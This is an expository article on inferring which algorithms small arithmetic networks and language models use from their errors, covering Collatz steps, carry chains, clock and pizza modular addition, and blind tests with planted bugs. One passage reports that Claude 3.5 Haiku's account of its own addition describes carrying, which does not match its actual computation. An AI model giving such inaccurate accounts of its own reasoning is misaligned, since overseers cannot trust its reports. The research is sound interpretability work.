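This experiment separates two procedures the networks might be using. A network might answer with the largest divisor it has detected, or with the most common GCD among pairs it cannot tell apart. In ordinary training, both procedures give the same answer because the smallest GCD in each group of such pairs is also the most common. In balanced training, all GCDs in a group are equally common, so the second procedure has no stable answer, while the first would still give 1. The networks' changing answers suggest that they were using the second procedure.

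In base 1000, balanced training eventually made the rules useless. By round 400, the network was giving 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, none of them more than 13 per cent of the time. It then began to learn individual GCDs, starting with the largest, and by round 740 it got 95 of the 100 right, though its errors had become much harder to describe.

*Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) describes an even clearer case of guessing. A network had to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. It was given only the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes. It was right 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for always answering "squarefree".

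Related tests gave no support for the idea that the network partly reconstructed the number from its remainders. Lowry-Duda then trained a network on only the remainders for 2 and 3, and it still scored 70.1 per cent. This is because 81 per cent of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41 per cent of even numbers are, so guessing only from whether the number is even would score about 70 per cent. Lowry-Duda notes that discussions with other mathematicians had often turned to algorithms for computing the answer, which obscured the fact that the network was only predicting it.

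### Long Collatz steps

Guessing is less useful when a task has millions of possible answers. Charton and Narayanan chose such a task from the Collatz problem, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. Their *long Collatz step* starts with an odd number and has two loops:

1. While the number n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2. This is an up-step.
2. While the number is even, halve it. The next odd number is the answer.

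For n = 53, one up-step gives 80. Four halvings then give 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. A network that has learned to halve at most three times would answer 10.

If the first loop runs k times and the second runs k′ times, the answer is

κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

The arithmetic is simple once k and k′ are known, but both depend on n. The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers, so a network can't do well by guessing a common one.

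Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25 per cent in base 3 to 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32. It was at least 88 per cent in all but one of the even bases, but below 72 per cent in most odd bases.

Accuracies for the odd bases also clustered around a few values, such as 37, 55 and 71 per cent. During training, each network's accuracy stayed at one of these levels for a while, then jumped to the next when the network learned numbers with a particular binary ending. Networks in every base learned the endings in the same order. The table shows the first seven endings.

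| Binary ending | Up-steps | Halvings | Example | Share of odd numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 9 → 7 | 25% | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 11 → 13 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 13 → 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 39 → 67 | 6.3% | 56.3% |
| 00101 | 1 | 3 | 37 → 7 | 6.3% | 62.5% |
| 10011 | 2 | 2 | 19 → 11 | 6.3% | 68.8% |
| 101111 | 4 | 1 | 47 → 121 | 3.1% | 71.9% |

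The base-3 network learned only the first ending, and the base-11 network learned only the first two. The base-11 network was right on at least 96.6 per cent of the numbers with those two endings and less than 1 per cent of the others. The networks for eleven odd bases, including 27, learned all seven endings. This shared order also explains why the base-15 and base-17 networks had such high error consistency.

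The binary ending of n determines the lengths of both loops. The number of up-steps equals the number of 1s at the end of n. The number of halvings also depends on the final digits. For example, a number ending in 01 has the form 4m + 1. One up-step turns it into 6m + 2, and one halving turns that into 3m + 1. If m is even, n ends in 001 and 3m + 1 is odd, so no further halving is needed. Charton and Narayanan proved a general version of this result for every k and k′.

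Even bases have an advantage because a number's last digits determine part of its binary ending. In base 32, the last digit alone gives the last five binary digits. In an odd base, the ending depends on every digit, and how those networks compute it is still unknown. Of 108 networks trained to convert numbers from one base to another, only eight reached 98 per cent accuracy, all in easy cases where one base was a multiple of the other.

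### Correct calculations with the wrong loop lengths

The answer to a long Collatz step is always odd, yet a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even. Even numbers made up 88 per cent of its errors, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from a network that couldn't tell odd from even. Charton and Narayanan explained this by dividing each wrong answer by the correct one. In 75.5 per cent of the errors, the result was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2, which means the network had stopped halving too soon.

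When it stopped depended on the number of up-steps. It made at most three halvings after one up-step, two after two, and one after three or four. The table shows what this rule predicts for four numbers that all reach 80 and should all give 5. (Numbers this small were very rare in training, so they serve only to illustrate the rule.)

| Start | Last four binary digits | Up-steps | Halvings made | Predicted answer |
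|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0101 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 35 | 0011 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 23 | 0111 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| 15 | 1111 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

On numbers that needed more halvings than these limits allowed, 99 per cent of the network's answers were wrong by a factor that was a power of 2. Such errors made up 33 per cent of all errors in base 3 and between 59 and 80 per cent in the other odd bases. They can't be coincidences, because the answers are often in the billions and an unrelated number would almost never be an exact multiple of the right one.

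A different error occurs when a number needs more up-steps than the network has learned. The base-26 network had learned up to six. For most numbers that needed more, its answer was close to the result of six up-steps and one halving. For example, 127 needs seven up-steps and one halving to reach 1,093. Six up-steps give 1,457, and halving that gives 728.5, about two-thirds of the right answer.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90 per cent of failures, the networks do the correct calculation but with the wrong loop lengths. This is a fair description for most odd bases but overstated for even ones. In base 26, only 3 per cent of errors were exact power-of-2 multiples of the right answer, while 56 per cent were odd numbers very close to such a multiple. The network was trained only on odd answers and could easily make its last digit odd, so it seems to have adjusted the result.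 In roughly another quarter of errors, the answer was also one or two digits too short.

These near misses are still good evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers counted an answer as near if it was within 0.1 per cent of a power-of-2 multiple. If wrong answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 0.3 per cent would fall that close by chance. An investigator who accepted only exact matches would have dismissed most of these near answers.

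The claim doesn't fit the most accurate networks. The base-24 network got 243 of 100,000 numbers wrong, and 84 per cent of its wrong answers were within 1 per cent of the right one. A wrong loop length would have changed the answer by a factor such as 2 or 2/3, so this network had usually found the right lengths and then made a mistake in the arithmetic. The first and last digits of its wrong answers tended to be correct, with the errors in between. Most of these failures came on numbers that needed at least eight up-steps.

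### A general algorithm or special cases

The errors could come from the correct two-loop algorithm with a faulty stopping rule, or from a growing list of special cases, each with its own binary ending and fixed calculation.

Several results suggest that the networks use a general algorithm. When a network learned a new ending, its accuracy on numbers with that ending rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. Charton and Narayanan write that it was as if the network already had a general template and needed only to recognize where to apply it. Earlier errors also support this interpretation, because before a network learned the ending 1101, it was already giving exactly twice the right answer for those numbers and needed only one more halving.

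The limits also seem to come from the loops rather than the arithmetic. Networks trained only to find the number reached after the up-steps showed the same staircase of accuracies, and one working in base 13 treated nearly every number as if it needed a single up-step. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), networks trained on single Collatz steps, which have no loops, reached full accuracy in all six bases tested when given enough examples.

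Other results favour special cases over a single loop. If the base-27 network had one faulty loop that never made more than three halvings, it would answer 10 for both 53 and 35, since both reach 80, but the observed pattern gives 20 for 35. No single limit on halvings explains this, but a rule based on the input's last four binary digits does. Those digits select one of seven fixed calculations, which the network applies even when it is the wrong one.

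The errors with too few up-steps also look more like the result of a fixed calculation than of a loop. A procedure that checked whether a number was even before halving it would never halve 1,457. But the base-26 network's answers are close to what the formula gives when k is 6 and k′ is 1, even though that result isn't a whole number.

Changing the training data also had a large effect. Charton and Narayanan trained networks on equal shares of numbers needing 1 to 16 up-steps, which included far more long loops. The odd-base networks learned almost nothing, with accuracies of about 1 per cent or less, and many even-base networks did worse than those trained on the original data. A network that already had the general algorithm should have benefited from more long examples. However, these networks started from scratch, so the result may only show that networks need many easy examples to begin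 learning.

The paper describes a general template but concludes that the networks don't learn a general algorithm valid for all inputs. In *Mathematical Discovery*, undated slides for a talk, Charton favours "a series of special cases" and suggests that the networks first sort the inputs into classes and then calculate. This seems the best interpretation of the errors. It differs from a heuristic ensemble because one class determines the whole calculation and no other rules contribute. We can't tell from the answers whether the seven calculations share parts inside the network.

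### What made the diagnosis possible

Each network had only one task, so the researchers didn't have to consider whether it had misunderstood the question or switched tasks. They also knew the correct procedure and how the numbers behave, so they could see that an answer four times too large corresponds to two missing halvings in a Collatz step.

The researchers could also test an explanation by training more networks. They changed the number base, the frequency of different answers, or the information in the input, and checked whether the errors changed as expected. They could do this many times because training took little computing. Charton and Narayanan's experiments each took a few hours on one machine with an old graphics processor, using public code. The guide to that code, *Int2Int* (2025), includes a GCD example in which the network again learns products of the base's divisors first.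 *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) describes such experiments as a promising way to explain networks in other applications. They are much harder to run on a large language model, which is expensive to retrain and was usually trained on text that outside researchers can't inspect.

The test sets had to be very large because some of the most informative errors are rare. Only about one odd number in 64 needs more than six up-steps, so a test of 100 numbers would contain one or two. Of the 100,000 numbers in the Collatz test, 1,545 needed more than six, which was enough to show what the base-26 network did with them.

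The test items also have to be varied. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a network to raise a number to a power and give the remainder after division by another number. Partway through training, the network answered 19 on all 10,012 test items whose correct answer was 91, which looked like one of Charton's fixed wrong answers. But the test contained only 512 different problems. After they removed the duplicates and generated more problems, the most common answer was 1, and 19 appeared mainly on common inputs.

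## Testing error-based diagnosis on networks whose workings are known

Charton and Narayanan inferred the Collatz networks' algorithm from their answers, without looking inside the networks to check. To find out how often such diagnoses are right, researchers can test error-based diagnosis on *reverse-engineered networks*, whose internal computation they already know because they worked it out by examining and altering the networks' parts or built it in by design.

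### A blind test

A fair test needs two people. The first assembles a set of networks and keeps a record of what each one computes, hidden from the second. Some networks should contain a planted bug, some should run a correct algorithm with random noise, and some should be ensembles of heuristics. A few should have faults that are unlikely to be in any existing library of known faults.

The second person can give the networks any problem but sees only their answers. For each network, they either name a faulty procedure and the conditions under which it goes wrong, or decline to name one. They also predict the network's answers to new items. They open the record only after completing both steps. A diagnosis that matches the record is a hit, naming a bug the network doesn't have is a false diagnosis, and naming nothing for a network with a planted bug is a miss.

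Suppose 20 of 40 networks have a planted bug, and the diagnostician names the right bug for 14, the wrong bug for two and none for four. On these networks, 14 of 16 diagnoses (88 per cent) are right. If the diagnostician also reports a bug in five of the 20 networks without one, only 14 of 21 diagnoses (67 per cent) are right. A test that used only networks with bugs would not reveal these false positives. The predictions for new items need a separate score, because a diagnosis can predict every answer and still be wrong about the mechanism.

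Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind. Several studies have done parts of it, mostly in reverse, by first working out a network's algorithm and then looking for the errors it should cause.

### Planting a bug

The surest way to know which algorithm a network runs is to write that algorithm. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. An investigator could write a program for column addition that ignores the carry whenever a column sums to exactly 10 and compile it into a network certain to have this bug.

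Such a network is easy to diagnose because it makes no slips and gives exactly the answers its program would give. Diagnosing it from those answers is the same task as the BUGGY game, in which teachers questioned a simulated pupil. Its weights also look very different from those of a trained network. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is more realistic in this respect because its networks were trained until their parts played the roles assigned by a known program. Both projects are meant to test methods that search for circuits inside networks, and neither seems to include a set of arithmetic bugs.

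Researchers can also create a fault by disabling part of a network they already understand. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks that add numbers. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carry, and a block of neurons then adds it. Kruthoff identified the neurons responsible for this last step. Disabling them should leave a network that adds each column correctly but never carries, so it would answer 72 for 47 + 35. Disabling only some of them would make a harder test, since the network might carry in some columns but not in others.

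### Failures on long carry chains

Quirke and Barez (2023) made the best-known prediction of a network's errors from its circuit in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the answer starting with the leftmost digit. They then examined which digits its three attention heads used, and disabled the heads one at a time.

For the middle digits of the answer, Quirke and Barez concluded that one head adds the two digits in the column. A second head detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither, and a third detects whether the column after that produces a carry. A block of neurons then turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit. They did not test this last step experimentally, and they did not explain how the network computes the first two digits of the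 answer.

The network therefore looks two columns ahead, compared with one in the lookahead rule that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for language models. It can handle 45 + 55 = 100, where a carry from the units passes through a single column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry passes through two such columns, so it starts too far to the right for the network to take it into account when writing the thousands digit. Quirke and Barez predicted failures on sums like this, and found that the network's loss on them was high and erratic. (Loss is a measure of how little probability a network gives to the right answer.)

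This check is less specific than it could be, because loss doesn't show which wrong digits the network wrote. An appendix also reports very low final loss for the whole class of sums in which a carry passes through a 9, though Quirke and Barez consider figures this detailed uninformative.

Their pseudocode predicts exact wrong answers, and these conflict with a later description of the network. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) write that the earlier network uses only column sums and carries from the adjacent column, and they give 0901 as its answer to 555 + 446. The table compares the two accounts.

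| Sum | Correct | Two columns ahead (2023 pseudocode) | One column ahead (2024 description) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 35 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 45 + 55 | 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |
| 3555 + 2446 | 6001 | 5001 | 5901 |

Both accounts predict failures on long carry chains, so such failures can't show which is right. The network's low loss on sums like 45 + 55 supports the 2023 account, while the answer 0901 supports the 2024 one. The later study trained its own one-layer network to reproduce the earlier results, so the two accounts may describe networks that learned slightly different methods. A few dozen wrong answers from each network would probably show which account fits it.

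Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers. They looked for the problems that early versions got wrong and added more of them to the training data. One early network answered −000000 when subtracting a number from itself, so they made such problems much more common in the data. Adding examples of long carries sped up training but didn't reduce the loss until the networks had a second layer and enough attention heads.

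Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. These accurate networks classify each column as producing a carry, producing none, or uncertain because it sums to 9. They resolve uncertain columns using the columns to their right. In 555 + 448, for example, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain until the units, 5 + 8, produce a carry. All 27 accurate networks that can add contain the parts this method needs, although their locations vary between networks.

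These networks are poor subjects for error-based diagnosis because they make so few errors. Quirke and colleagues produced more errors by keeping only the parts of a network that they had mapped and replacing all other activations with averages. A five-digit addition network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy. A six-digit network that could also subtract retained about half its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37 per cent on those with negative answers.

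The errors fell on particular digits of the answer, and the missing parts were attention heads at those positions. The map had left them out because disabling any one of them has almost no effect, since the others compensate. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction back to at least 94 per cent. The errors thus revealed a gap in the researchers' account of the network, the same account that a blind test would have used to check diagnoses.

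### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can also use different methods yet both make no errors. The standard example is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock face, where p is 12, 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes in its summary of their work, p was 113. The network places each number a on a circle at the point

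(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. It combines the points for a and b to find the angle w(a + b), and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the right answer. The network uses several circles with different values of k and adds up their scores. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the relevant components.

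Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and describe another, the pizza, that some similar networks learn. Instead of adding the angles, a pizza network averages the two points and uses the position of the midpoint inside the circle. Its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the score when the two points are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A single circle can't distinguish these sums, so pizza networks also rely on several circles.

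With p = 59, clock and pizza networks both reached 100 per cent accuracy, so their answers were identical and their error consistency is undefined. Their scores differ, however, because in a pizza network the score for the right answer depends on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in one network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. An investigator who can see a model's probabilities may therefore be able to distinguish methods that produce identical answers.

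Damage also makes the difference visible in the networks' answers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b in this way.

The formula predicts which sums a network should get wrong. In the pizza network, the extra factor reduces the k = 17 circle's score to less than 3 per cent of its full strength when a and b differ by 26 or 33. The k = 3 circle still has about half its strength for those pairs, so it can compensate. The formula also predicts some specific wrong answers. On the k = 17 circle, an answer that is 7 too high or too low scores 99.4 per cent as much as the right one. A network with only this circle and a little noise should often be wrong by 7, a pattern that no faulty version of column addition would produce.

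McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the circles well. The sets are approximate when p has no suitable factors. McCracken and colleagues found this structure in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of circles usually grew only with the logarithm of p.

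If this account is right, someone who diagnosed a pizza network as a clock would be right about the general algorithm but wrong about how the network carries it out. Only the detailed description predicts which sums a damaged network will fail on. The sealed record in a blind test should therefore specify how detailed a diagnosis must be to count as correct.

The recorded account of how a network works can also be wrong. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations. Stander and others then examined permutation networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

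Earlier studies found no simple pattern in networks that had learned modular multiplication, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a clear one appears when the numbers are arranged as powers of a single base. Multiplying the numbers then amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. A network that was off by one exponent would answer 4 or 1 instead. An investigator who looked for patterns in the digits or sizes of the errors would probably consider those answers random.

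### Answers that are wrong by ten

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) is one of the few studies of language models that compare an account of the internal calculation with the model's actual mistakes. It examines GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These older models represent each number on a kind of helix, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a line that tracks the number's size.

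Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, middle layers build a helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values calculated from this account, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several.

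GPT-J got 19.5 per cent of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Probably few of the answers that were 10 too low came from dropping a carry, as in 36 + 59 = 85, though that is the obvious diagnosis. A carry can be dropped only if the units digits sum to at least 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that this was not significantly more common when the answer was 10 too low than when it wasn't. The sample included several hundred answers that were 10 too low, so they would probably have seen a difference if even a fifth had been dropped carries.

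The researchers rejected that diagnosis using only the problems and the answers, but they had to examine the model's internals to find a better one. GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. Smaller numbers also tend to score higher, which would explain why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high. This explanation fits the errors well, but the researchers didn't alter the final stage to see whether the errors changed.

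In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found another way to add without carrying. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates the answer at around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. The model's explanation, when it is asked how it got the answer, describes the ordinary method of carrying the 1, so the explanation is poor evidence of what the model did.

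A method like this can produce errors that look like dropped carries. Suppose a model estimates a sum, then picks the nearest number with the right last digit. If its estimate for 36 + 59 is below 90, it will answer 85. The table shows how a second sum distinguishes a low estimate from a dropped carry.

| Sum | Correct | Dropped carry | Estimate 6 to 14 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
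| 32 + 54 | 86 | 86 | 76 |

The interpretability company Goodfire describes a related mechanism, in which a model's addition module solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the answer's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The numbers 4 and 24 have the same remainders as 14, so if the module failed to represent the answer's approximate size, it could be wrong by exactly 10.

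None of these accounts provides an undisputed answer key for a blind test. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, and concluded that the models use a collection of heuristics. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain remainder could be one of those heuristics or part of a clock, so the sealed record for GPT-J would depend on which description its author preferred.

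The helix may also matter less in newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model's activations that control its answer. The directions that best matched periodic patterns accounted for 84 per cent of that control in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B.

Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it represents the whole number before it starts. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of the activations that seems to hold the rest of the number. The model still wrote the original first digit, but in 77.6 per cent of cases the second digit came from the other number. A wrong second digit may therefore come from a calculation error made before the model wrote anything.

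### One circuit behind different failures

A model that solves an arithmetic problem in one format but fails in another may seem to use a different procedure for each. Naganna and colleagues tested this in three Llama 3 models, presenting problems as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy could vary widely with format. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 96.9 per cent of multiplication problems right as code, 75.4 per cent as bare symbols and 65.3 per cent as word problems.

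Researchers took problems that Llama-3-8B had solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as a bare arithmetic expression. They identified the heuristic neurons that all three formats share, and copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

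Different errors in different formats therefore don't have to come from separate circuits, because the same neurons can produce the right answer in both formats if they have the right activations. However, the researchers copied these activations from a successful run on the same numbers. They took them from the second half of the model, where simple probes can already read the answer, so the transfer may have supplied the finished result instead of repairing the calculation. Their method also included transfers from runs with different numbers, which would help to settle this, but they discuss only the matching transfers and the random neurons.

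The experiment best supports the claim that the formats share a final stage. It does not show why the activations were wrong in the failed run. For instance, the model may have encoded the problem incorrectly in an earlier layer rather than made a mistake in the arithmetic.

Other models may share less circuitry between related problems. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b uses substantially different computations for closely related arithmetic problems. If its accuracy drops from one kind of problem to another, an investigator could reasonably suspect a change of procedure, but the same drop in a Llama model might come from a single circuit that received different inputs.
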